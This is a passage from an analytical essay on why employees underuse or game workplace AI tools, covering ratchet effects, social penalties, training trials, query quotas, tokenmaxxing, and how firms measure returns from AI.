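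Gibbons formalized the ratchet effect in 1987. An employer who learns that a job takes less time than she thought will want to cut the piece rate, so a worker who foresees this says nothing. Lazear had argued a year earlier that a suitable set of piece rates could prevent the problem. They disagreed mainly because Lazear assumed that employers could make binding promises about future pay and Gibbons assumed they could not. The ratchet effect may also help explain why piece rates in Sialkot were so rigid. If owners had made a habit of never changing rates, so that workers would not be afraid to reveal faster methods, they would also have been reluctant to raise them for a slower die.

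The same logic applies to an office worker with a target. Suppose an analyst writes 10 reports a week at four hours each, and AI cuts this to three hours. If she tells her manager and the target rises to 13 reports, she works 39 hours and has gained one hour a week. If she keeps quiet, she gains 10 hours. She also avoids the risk of a week when the tool is down or making mistakes and 13 reports take her 52 hours.

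If an analyst keeps quiet about the time AI saves her, her firm gets nothing from the tool. The usage log shows that she uses it every day, but she still writes 10 reports a week, so the firm may conclude that the tool doesn't save time.

If the firm promised not to raise her target for a year, she would have less reason to hide the gain but still no reason to share it. Paying her for each report above 10 would give her a reason to share it. She would also have to believe that her next manager would keep the bargain, a difficulty Gibbons pointed out. Hiding a gain is probably easier in an office than in a factory, because good analysis is harder to count than leather panels. But when output is hard to count, it is also harder for the employer to set a higher target, so the ratchet effect may be weaker for salaried staff. The factory studies are not enough to determine whether it is.

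### Fear of losing the job

Employees may worry more about losing their jobs than about being given a higher target. If AI lets each member of a ten-person team do the same work in 20% less time, eight people can do the work of ten. An employee who reports the time she saves therefore strengthens the case for cutting two jobs. But refusing to use the tool would not protect her if the other nine used it, because she would then be the slowest person on the team. Fear of job loss is thus a better reason to hide gains than to avoid AI.

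Employees can have reason to avoid AI if using it speeds up their replacement. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, notes that workers may think that relying on an AI system shows how little they add to it or helps train it to take over.

Blake (2026), in *47% of Workers Resist AI, Billions in Investments Fail*, attributes the often-repeated 47% figure to a survey of 11,838 workers in 40 countries by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, and gives fear of being replaced as the main cause of resistance. The headline is misleading because the 47% is a share of employees expected to use AI, not of all workers. In Australia, Gartner (2026) found that 38% of employees were expected to use it. If that were also true across the 40 countries, the people resisting AI would be about 18% of all employees.

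Blake does not say what counted as resisting. It could mean refusing to open the tool, using it less than the employer wants, or only complaining about it, which are very different problems for an employer. Other Gartner figures suggest that refusal is unlikely to explain all of the resistance. Of the Australians who were expected to use AI, 85% had tools from their employer and 86% also used personal AI tools to work faster or do harder tasks. If the 47% and the 86% came from the same group of people, at least a third of that group would be resisting AI while choosing to use it. Some of the resistance would then have to be to the employer's tools or plans rather than to AI itself. This is a rough check, because the Australian figures come from only about 220 people.

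In a July 2025 survey, Gartner (2025) found that 65% of employees were excited about using AI at work. It rejected what it said was a common view among executives, that AI adds little value because staff resist it, and put more of the blame on rushed introductions. Employees can like AI and still object to how their employer is introducing it. Gartner sells advice to managers, so it has some interest in describing the problem as one that better management can fix.

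Training probably does little to reduce the fear of job loss. CFO Dive, a trade publication, quotes Gartner as saying that standard software training does not improve employees' feelings about AI or build trust. Training makes a tool easier to learn, but it does not address an employee's fear that she will lose her job after she has learned it.

### Looking lazy

Using AI can also make an employee look bad. In four experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that participants expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated for using AI, and others did. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) also report, in the project poster *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, that people judged employees who got help from AI more harshly than those who got help elsewhere or had none. In a hiring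 task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did.

Employees who use AI can be judged less competent even when their work is identical. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers the same code and varied only the description of how the engineer had produced it. Reviewers who thought the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people are much less critical of using AI for practical tasks, such as coding or scheduling, than for social tasks, where using it suggests that the person doesn't care.

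Reviewers may have a fair reason to mark down work done with AI. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's own skill if AI may have written much of it, so a reviewer who wants to know how good she is without AI is right to give it less weight. But if she will always have AI at work, her employer should care about what she can do with it.

### Does being watched change how people use AI?

Almog tested whether these worries affect behaviour when money is at stake. In July 2025, he hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" or "truck". For each image, they chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back for double the pay, based partly on a score from a human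 resources specialist.

The specialist saw how many answers each worker got right and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers knew which group they were in, and knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task with the same AI. Whether the specialist could see them using the AI should therefore not have mattered.

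Making workers' AI use visible reduced how often they switched to the AI's answer from 30.5% to 26.2%, and lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but these were no more accurate.

Almog's model explains the loss with a rule for when a worker switches to the AI's answer. Suppose she thinks her own answer has probability p of being right and the AI's has probability κ. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalise each switch λ times as much as a wrong answer, she switches only when p is below κ − λ. With κ = 0.85 and λ = 0.1, a worker who is 80% sure of her own answer will keep it, even though she thinks the AI's is more likely to be right.

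When Almog rehired some of the workers and asked them to rate each other, they did penalise switching. Three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, which makes λ about a third, even though the workers' earnings depended only on their own and their partner's accuracy. A worker who expected a penalty that large would ignore the AI whenever she was more than about 52% sure of her own answer. Switching fell much less than that would suggest, so most workers probably expected a smaller penalty.

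Workers seemed most worried about looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose whether their public feedback would describe them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more than average. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good records on Upwork did not remove the effect.

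Almog thinks the effect is probably larger in ordinary workplaces, where employees are less sure what their managers are looking for. That is plausible, but freelancers who depend on public reviews may care more than most people about how they look to others. Fear of being judged explains only part of why the workers underused the AI. If they had always taken its answer, they would have been right about 85% of the time. Workers whose use was private scored about six percentage points lower, and those whose use was visible scored another 2.7 points lower.

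### Using AI in secret

If people are judged for using AI, some will use it without telling anyone. Reif told PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* that she began her research after employees at several organisations said they were hesitant about AI because of how using it would look rather than what it produced. Almog cites an experiment by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Employee surveys such as Gallup's may therefore understate regular use.

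Secret use slows adoption by everyone else. Gartner reported in its December 2025 release that 37% of employees did not use AI, although they could, because their co-workers were not using it. If some of those co-workers are hiding their use, a team can have several regular users and appear to have none. An employee who hides a useful technique also cannot teach it to co-workers.

If employees use personal accounts, the employer also can't see which tasks AI helps with or control what company data they paste into a chatbot. Some employees may instead make a show of using AI. Gartner warns HR chiefs that staff may "perform" change without adopting it, because taking part gives them access to opportunities.

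### Objections to the work itself

Some employees hold back for reasons that have little to do with their own pay, time or reputation. Many non-users told Gallup, for example, that they opposed AI on ethical grounds. A bonus like the one in Sialkot would probably not change these employees' minds.

Others object to the quality of what AI produces. According to HR Grapevine (2026), employees report spending nearly two hours dealing with each instance of "workslop", or low-quality AI output. Suppose someone saves 30 minutes by sending a colleague an unchecked AI report, and the colleague spends two hours fixing it. The firm has lost an hour and a half, but the figures show the sender as a productive regular user, and the colleague may look slow to adapt.

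An employee who refuses to send unchecked AI work, or asks her colleagues not to, is protecting the employer's return on the tool. Managers can test her objection by recording both the time senders save and the time recipients spend correcting AI-assisted work.

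## What do training, support and mandates do to AI use?

An employee may not use an AI tool because she doubts it would help, would need time to learn it, expects her employer to keep the benefit, or has never got round to trying it. Seeing colleagues use the tool can reduce her doubt, and paid training can give her time to learn. A bonus or more interesting work can give her a share of the benefit. A usage mandate, which requires employees to use the tool a minimum amount, can overcome inertia. Employers have tried all of these measures, but there is much more evidence on whether they get people to start using a tool than on whether people keep using it.

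### Seeing colleagues use the tool

In early 2026, Microsoft gave tens of thousands of its engineers AI agents that write and run code from typed commands. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), an article for engineering managers, reports that engineers had 216% higher odds of trying one of these agents, Copilot CLI, if more than a quarter of their colleagues under the same senior manager used it. The increase in probability is smaller. For example, if 20% of engineers without such colleagues tried the tool, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds 216% higher would be 0.79, which is a 44% chance.

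Engineers in the same department work on similar code, so a tool that suits one probably suits the others. This similarity, rather than influence, may explain some of the difference. Colleagues also mattered mainly for whether an engineer first tried the tool, while continued use depended on how well it fitted the engineer's work.

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, told Fortune (2025) that employees whose managers use AI are twice as likely to adopt it. The type of work may explain both the managers' and the employees' use, as it may explain the link Gallup found between manager support and use.

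### Training

In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam. They randomly assigned the students to work without AI, or to have optional access to a language model with or without about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used AI from 26% to 41%. The trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher, about a third of a letter grade, than those who had access without training. Students with access but no training wrote shorter answers than those without AI and did not score higher.

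Chen and Bao's imprecise estimates suggest that training helped mainly by getting more students to use AI. If that were its only effect, the whole average gain of 0.27 grade points would come from the extra 15% of students who used AI, and each of them would have gained 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8 grade points. A gain of nearly two letter grades is hard to believe, so either the training also helped in other ways or the true average gain is smaller than 0.27.

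Even a small lasting effect would pay for such a short course. In the licence example, a regular user is worth $2,208 a year and an hour of an employee's time costs $60, so ten minutes of training costs $10 per person. If one in ten of the extra users, or 1.5% of trainees, became regular users, the firm would gain about $33 per trainee in a year. An eight-hour course costs $480 per person, so 22% of trainees would have to become regular users because of it for the firm to break even in a year. But Chen and Bao's experiment took place in a single sitting, so it gives no evidence of how many students would keep using AI.

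Telling people exactly how to use AI can make things worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Copilot. Working in pairs, they had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs worked however they liked, while the other half had to meet on a video call, talk through the plan and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

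The pairs with the set procedure produced far fewer documents, and these were of lower quality. Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers classified, 77 could not meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the procedure. The result is therefore better evidence about the harm of imposing a procedure at short notice than about the procedure itself.

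Each person then wrote a second document alone. Those from the set-procedure group were first trained to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" to question and correct, while the others had ordinary training in its features. The thought-partner training seemed to improve the strongest documents. However, all of its sessions were in the afternoon and all of the ordinary ones were in the morning, so the time of day could explain some of the difference. An AI model also graded the documents, and their length affected its grades. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they did not measure whether anyone used it more in the following weeks.

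The benefit of access to AI seems to depend on skills that training in a tool's features may not teach. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days studying how language models work, using either ChatGPT or any other resources. The ChatGPT group did better on average, but students who were good at questioning a chatbot and checking its answers gained much more than the others, some of whom gained little or did worse. Giving beginners an outline of the main topics in a suggested order made their results less uneven. Anand and Idan sensibly recommend that firms offer short training in questioning chatbots and checking their answers, but no group in their experiment received such training.

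Australian government trials of Copilot offer similar lessons but had weaker designs. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*, 75% of participants who had at least three forms of training felt confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had one. People who like a tool probably sign up for more courses, so this difference likely overstates the effect of training. Confidence also did not always lead to use, as only about one in three participants used Copilot daily. The Australian Treasury (2025) concluded that staff in its trial had limited training and little time to learn, and usage was low.

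In a November 2025 survey, the New York Fed (2026) found that a sizable share of US workers considered AI training important, but that many employers provided neither tools nor training. In Denmark, by contrast, most employers in occupations exposed to AI encourage chatbot use. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that this encouragement increases adoption.

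Compulsory training can fail. Cisco's chief people officer, Francine Katsoudas, said that mandatory AI training did not lead to lasting use and even had "a bit of a negative impact", according to Briefly's news digest *Despite the hype, AI hasn't changed work*. She said it worked better to let engineers choose among half a dozen tools. This is one executive's account, and engineers who can choose their tools may also be those with the most use for them. But it fits the Gap experiment, in which people did worse with a compulsory procedure than when they used Copilot in their own way.

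Two large trials should give better evidence on whether the effects of training last. Alfaro et al. (2026) registered one of them, *Moving Laggards*, with about 10,000 employees of one of Europe's largest banks. They planned to assign each employee at random to short training sessions, emails that encourage AI use and share examples, both, or neither. The main outcome is how many messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, and the researchers will also check use in weeks five to eight. They are especially interested in "laggards", who have access to AI but have not made it part of their work.

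*A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026) is testing a three-hour course at about 300 BBVA bank branches in Spain and Mexico. The course is for more than 700 relationship managers, who handle the bank's business with particular clients. The study assigns whole branches, rather than individuals, to take the course now or about six months later, because colleagues in the same branch would share what they learned. It will measure AI use, sales and customer satisfaction. Neither trial has reported results yet.

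### Giving employees part of the gain

Training gives an employee little reason to use a tool if her employer will take the time it saves. A one-off bonus helped persuade some of Sialkot's football makers to adopt a new die, but there is not yet comparable evidence for AI. Researchers at Harvard Business School, LMU Munich and Siemens are testing incentives for engineers in *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, a randomised trial due to run until the end of 2027.

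Employers can also share the gains from AI by giving people better work. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University and two colleagues interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company, according to an October 2026 report by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Those whose employers required them to use AI said their work had lost its meaning, which also made them less motivated to learn new skills.

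The researchers then spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that were alike in size, pay and type of work, and had the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one division, the manager presented it as a way to draft documents faster. The paralegals there used it only for existing tasks, and said they felt like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked the paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals started using the tool for legal research, swapped tips and asked to join strategy meetings with the lawyers. They used the tool 58% more than the first division and experimented with it 70% more.

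A pitch about faster turnaround implies that the time paralegals save will go to others, so it is unsurprising that it did not inspire them. The second manager's division heard a better pitch, but it also had formal training, weekly lunches to share what people had learned, sessions with the vendor, mentoring on harder tasks and time set aside each week to explore the tool. A comparison of two divisions cannot separate the effect of the pitch from the effect of this support, or rule out that the second manager was better at the job. Karunakaran says that without the support, employees would see the promise as "cheap talk".

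### A quota of 200 queries a month

In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp. Unlike most researchers, they could read the full text of every question that employees asked the company's AI assistant. The company had built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and a sales pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of 40 to 60.

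The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once would get a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

By the end of April, 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1% had. The mandate started everywhere on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried the tool anyway. But 31% of employees first used it in April, twice as many as in its first month, so the mandate probably accounts for much of the rise. About 41% had still not submitted a query after three months, so either some branches did not enforce the fine or many employees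 did not fear it.

Many employees who used the assistant did so to meet the target. Among active employees, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200 queries, and 95% were 220 or fewer. Use was also heaviest just before the deadline. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7% to 8% for each of the last few days.

Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it was personal, off-task, or an exact repeat of one the same employee had asked that month. They used an AI model to sort the queries, and it agreed well with human readers on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries were low quality. The true share of pointless queries may well be higher, because the measure misses work questions whose answers the employee didn't need. But a few of the repeats may have been attempts to get a better answer.

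### How can a lower target show what the higher one did?

After three months, branches told head office that employees found the 200-query target too time-consuming. Head office cut it to 100 in July without looking at the query logs. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took the new target as a suggestion. Nineteen branches switched in July and eight more by December, while 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year.

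This confusion made it possible to estimate the effect of the cut. Suppose that average use falls from 100 to 65 queries in a branch that switches in July, and from 100 to 94 in one that doesn't. The fall of six in the second branch is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, perhaps because of holidays or fading interest. The other 29 are then the effect of the lower target. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. With many branches that switch at different times, the calculation becomes a regression:

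Y = αᵢ + λₜ + β × LowerTarget + ε

Y is the number of queries that employee i submits in month t. αᵢ captures whatever is constant about the employee, such as her job, and λₜ captures whatever affects all branches in the same month. LowerTarget is 1 if her branch has switched to the target of 100 queries and 0 if it hasn't, so β is the effect of switching. ε captures everything else.

Gong and colleagues estimate that the lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About 26 of these, or 90%, were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries that were not repeated fell by about three, which is not statistically significant. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month.

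| Behaviour of active users | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted exactly the target | 12% | 11% |
| Exceeded the target by more than 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of queries repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Employees still treated 100 as a target, but many more went beyond it. Even people who had tried the assistant before the mandate submitted fewer low-quality queries once the target fell, so the higher target had led some of the employees most interested in the tool to waste time on such queries.

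Sales rose by 7% among the salespeople whose branches switched. This figure is less certain than the others, with a margin of error from about 1% to 14%, because it covers just over 500 salespeople in eight branches. The result held when the researchers left out any one branch and when they used a statistical test designed for small numbers of branches.

The time saved also seems too small to explain such a large increase on its own. If a pointless query takes two minutes, 26 of them take 52 minutes, less than 1% of a working month. The quota may have done more harm than the lost time suggests, because employees rushed to meet it in the last days of the month, when salespeople might otherwise have been closing deals. Employees may also have used the assistant better once they stopped making pointless queries to meet the quota. Gong and colleagues cannot separate these explanations.

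The branches were not randomly assigned to the lower target, so those that switched may have differed from the others in ways that also affected sales. For example, a branch whose managers acted quickly on the memo may be better run. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups beforehand, and the groups' AI use and sales had followed similar trends. But employees in branches that later switched had submitted an average of 88 queries a month, against 67 in the others, and with only 42 branches, a real difference of that size might not be statistically significant.

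The study gives good evidence that, at one firm, a target of 200 produced much more pointless use than a target of 100. It can't show that 100 was the best target, because no branch tried 50 or dropped the mandate. It also can't show whether employees would have kept using the assistant without a rule. The logs record what employees asked but not whether they used the answers.

### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, several technology companies had a similar problem with a more expensive measure, token use. Their engineers use AI agents that can run for hours, and the companies pay by the token. "Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible to show commitment to AI or improve one's ranking.

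A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked token use by the company's more than 85,000 employees. It listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Fortune, April 2026). Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Fortune, May 2026), or about 700 million per employee, which would take more than ten years to read full-time. Much of this could still have been useful, because coding agents reread large files repeatedly as they work. But a token count can't be used to tell whether an agent is fixing a difficult bug or repeating failed attempts.

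Gergely's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, reports that developers at Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and other large companies deliberately used up tokens just to meet usage targets. Amazon told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several employees told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching it anyway. Publishing usage figures can therefore create a target even when a company doesn't intend one.

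This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. MedTech's staff mainly wasted their own working time, but tokenmaxxing also increases the company's bill. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens. Meta and Amazon stopped tracking use in this way, and an Amazon senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes a general decline in tokenmaxxing as company policy, though IBM sells AI services and has an interest in how customers judge them.

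Leaderboards may still have helped some people start using AI. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, says they give hesitant developers a fairly low-stakes way to explore new tools. This fits the rise in first use at MedTech, but it is DORA's judgement, not an experimental result. Leaderboards also mostly reward people who already use AI heavily, and someone in 40,000th place has little reason to care about reaching 39,000th.

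### Tying reviews and jobs to AI use

Some employers have tied AI use to performance reviews, hiring and dismissal. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo he made public in April 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation. The company would ask about it in performance and peer reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, had not signed up for AI coding tools within about a week.

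These announcements are evidence of what employers demand, but not of the results. The requirements also differ in how easily employees can game them. Coinbase's engineers only had to sign up, which left little to fake but fell far short of regular use. A reviewer can judge an employee's account of how AI has changed her work, but reviewing her token count encourages her to use AI just to raise it. LeadDev warns that once adoption becomes a metric, it can become a matter of managing impressions.

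A performance review that rewards AI use could also conflict with how people judge their colleagues. In Almog's experiment, workers used AI less when an evaluator could see it, because they expected it to count against them. Making AI use an explicit expectation might remove that worry. *Behavioral Interventions and AI Adoption Among Workers (Germany)*, a trial of whether information and clear policies on AI use increase adoption, tests something close to this but has no results yet.

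Pressure to use AI may harm employees who don't know what they are supposed to use it for. Makridis found that frequent AI users reported more burnout where their organisation had no clear AI strategy, and that a clear strategy tended to reverse this. Overworked people may also turn to AI more often, so the survey data can't show that unguided use causes burnout.

The evidence for mandates is strongest for getting employees to try a tool, and a firm doesn't need a monthly quota to do that. It could require employees to try the tool on three of their own tasks, in paid time and with a colleague who already uses it, and then let them decide whether to keep using it. Nobody seems to have tested this against a quota, but a firm with several branches could do so by randomly assigning each branch one of the two rules.

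## How much of the gain from using AI reaches the employer?

Training and quotas can get more employees to use an AI tool, but more use is worth paying for only if it improves the work. An employer pays for access, and the gain comes from use. If access does nothing for people who ignore the tool, the two effects have a simple relationship:

effect of access = share who use the tool × effect of use

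Suppose a firm gives 100 employees a tool, 25 of them use it, and it saves each user 8% of their time. The average saving across all 100 is 2%. A firm that knows only the 2% can't tell whether it has a good tool with few users or a weak tool that everyone uses. Training might help if few people use a good tool, but it would be wasted if everyone already uses a weak one.

A comparison of users with non-users would mostly reflect who chooses to use the tool. If a firm instead gives access to employees at random, the difference in outcomes between those with and without access is the effect of access. Dividing that difference by the share of employees with access who use the tool gives the effect of using it.

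### Access and use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. It covered 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job, who handled order problems by text chat. In early 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an AI assistant for four weeks. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

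Agents used the assistant in 21.5% of chats. About 18% of agents never used it and 6% used it in every chat. Busier agents used it less, so the average over agents' working days was higher, at 28.7%. The study's estimate of how much access raised use, after adjusting for differences between agents and days, was about 25%.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time taken to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
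| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers who came back with the same problem within three days | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

The effect of use is roughly four times the effect of access, as expected when about a quarter of chats involve the tool. For ratings, the adjusted share was 22.8%, so the effect of access is 0.228 × 0.184 = 0.042. Ni and colleagues also found no significant change in the results of agents who had access but never used the assistant, which supports the assumption that access alone has no effect.

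The average chat lasted 466 seconds, so access saved about 5 seconds a chat, or 85 minutes of chat time per 1,000 chats. Agents handled nearly three chats at once, so access probably saved closer to half an hour of paid time.

There are signs that the assistant would work less well in the chats where agents chose to ignore it, so using it in every chat might have shortened Alibaba's chats by less than 4.1%. The fifth of agents with the worst earlier ratings used it in 39% of their chats, and access raised their average rating by 0.81 points. The fifth with the best ratings used it in 18%, and access lowered their average rating by 0.28 points. With access, their customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often. Ni and colleagues think the assistant led the best agents to spend more time in other chats while a customer waited.

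Some of this contrast may be a statistical artefact. The researchers ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and the lowest-rated would probably have moved towards the average anyway, like the Copilot sceptics in North Carolina. The bottom fifth's estimated gain of 0.81 points is about as large as the whole rise in ratings among those who had the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean equally low-rated agents without the assistant did not improve at all, which would be surprising. The averages in the table don't have this problem because they don't depend on the ranking. But if even part of the harm to the best agents is real, they were right to make little use of the assistant.

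### Where does the saved time go?

In the Alibaba trial, the company could see from its logs when a chat was shorter. In most office jobs, nobody records what happens to the time workers save, so researchers have to ask them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and linked their answers to payroll records. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, software development, teaching and office clerical work.

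About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use. Where employers did not encourage it, supply a company chatbot or offer training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. These comparisons are between workers in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience, but they are not an experiment, and the employers that did the most may differ in other ways. Encouragement may also bring in people who have less to gain, which would lower the average benefit per user.

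Most users saved much less than an hour a day. In an earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard, the average saving was 3%, or just over an hour in a Danish working week of 37 hours. 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. People may be reluctant to report extra breaks in a survey, but the answers give little support to the idea that most of the saved time goes to leisure.

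Some of the gain goes into work that AI itself creates. About 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did not. Around 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. People who don't use a chatbot can also end up with more to do. Among teachers who had never used one at work, 10% reported new tasks, mostly related to their students' use of AI. The simple formula leaves out such effects because it assumes that AI affects only its users.

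The researchers measured the effect on pay by comparing how users' and non-users' earnings changed after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Two years after the release, chatbots had made no detectable difference to users' earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than 2%. This was also true of people who used a chatbot every day and of people who said it saved them more than an hour a day. However, users were more likely to have changed occupations, and the earnings of those who did grew faster.

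Stable pay doesn't show whether employers gained from AI. If employees produce more for the same pay, the employer keeps the whole gain. But payroll records would look the same if employees produced no more than before, and the firms' financial data available to the researchers stopped in 2022. According to the payroll records, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their total hours, so any return by the end of 2024 had to come from more or better output, not a smaller wage bill.

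More recent survey answers suggest much larger savings. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 people by the consulting firm BCG, 74% of office workers without managerial duties were regular AI users, and 42% of those users said it saved them at least a full working day a week. But 66% of these users got little or no guidance on what to do with the time, and 58% did not put it into more strategic work, compared with 36% of leaders.

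That 58% does not measure waste, because a payroll clerk who spends the saved time clearing a backlog is useful to her employer without doing anything strategic. A better check is how much extra output BCG's figures imply. If 74% of workers are regular users, 42% of those save a fifth of their week and nobody else saves any time, the average saving is 0.74 × 0.42 × 0.2, or about 6% of working time. If all of that time became output, firms should have noticed the increase.

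### What do firms count as a return?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, about a twentieth of what BCG's figures imply.

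The 0.29% is approximate because executives chose from five broad categories, and the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% might well have chosen "no impact". The sample also includes many smaller firms and firms that use AI for one minor purpose, whereas BCG surveyed people at companies with at least $100 million in revenue. Those differences could explain some of the gap between 6% and 0.29%, but probably not most of it.

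Other well-known figures are based on different definitions of a return. Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, reports in Fortune that only 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, had a financial result to report, according to a count by the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, cites a McKinsey finding that 37% of organisations see any effect on operating profit. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about cost savings, as described in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who looked at company accounts.

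| Named in | Covers | What counts as a return | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 firms | More sales per employee, in the executive's estimate | 89% saw no effect |
| Stoller | Nearly 17,000 projects at S&P 500 firms | A reported financial result, such as savings or new revenue | 3% had one |
| Loran | Organisations | Any effect on operating profit | 37% saw one |
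| Axios | Nearly 1,000 companies | Size of cost savings | 40% saved less than 10% |
| Peck | S&P 500 firms other than seven big technology companies | Higher revenue per worker and profit margins | Both flat |

The 3% counts only projects with a reported financial result, so it is not a success rate. It leaves out a project that saves money if the company never reports the amount, and most of the benefits that companies did report were time savings. The share of companies with at least one reported financial result could also be much higher than 3%. If a company runs 50 projects and each has an independent 3% chance of such a result, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them has one. Similar caution applies to the claim, which Estrada (2025) reported in Fortune, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

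The definitions also miss different kinds of gain. Domino's used to pay an outside team thousands of dollars a month to track competitors' prices, but replaced it with AI agents that cost $20 to $30 a week, according to the company that runs the agents. This saving raises profit but leaves sales per employee unchanged. Conversely, a firm whose sales per employee rise by 1% could still lose money on AI, because that measure ignores what the tools cost. None of the five figures quite measures realised value, which counts every gain and subtracts every cost.

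A saving of less than 10%, which 40% of Bain's companies reported, might disappoint executives who expected more, but it could still be several times the cost of the tools. The Axios article doesn't give that cost, so we can't tell whether these companies saved more than they spent.

### The productivity J-curve

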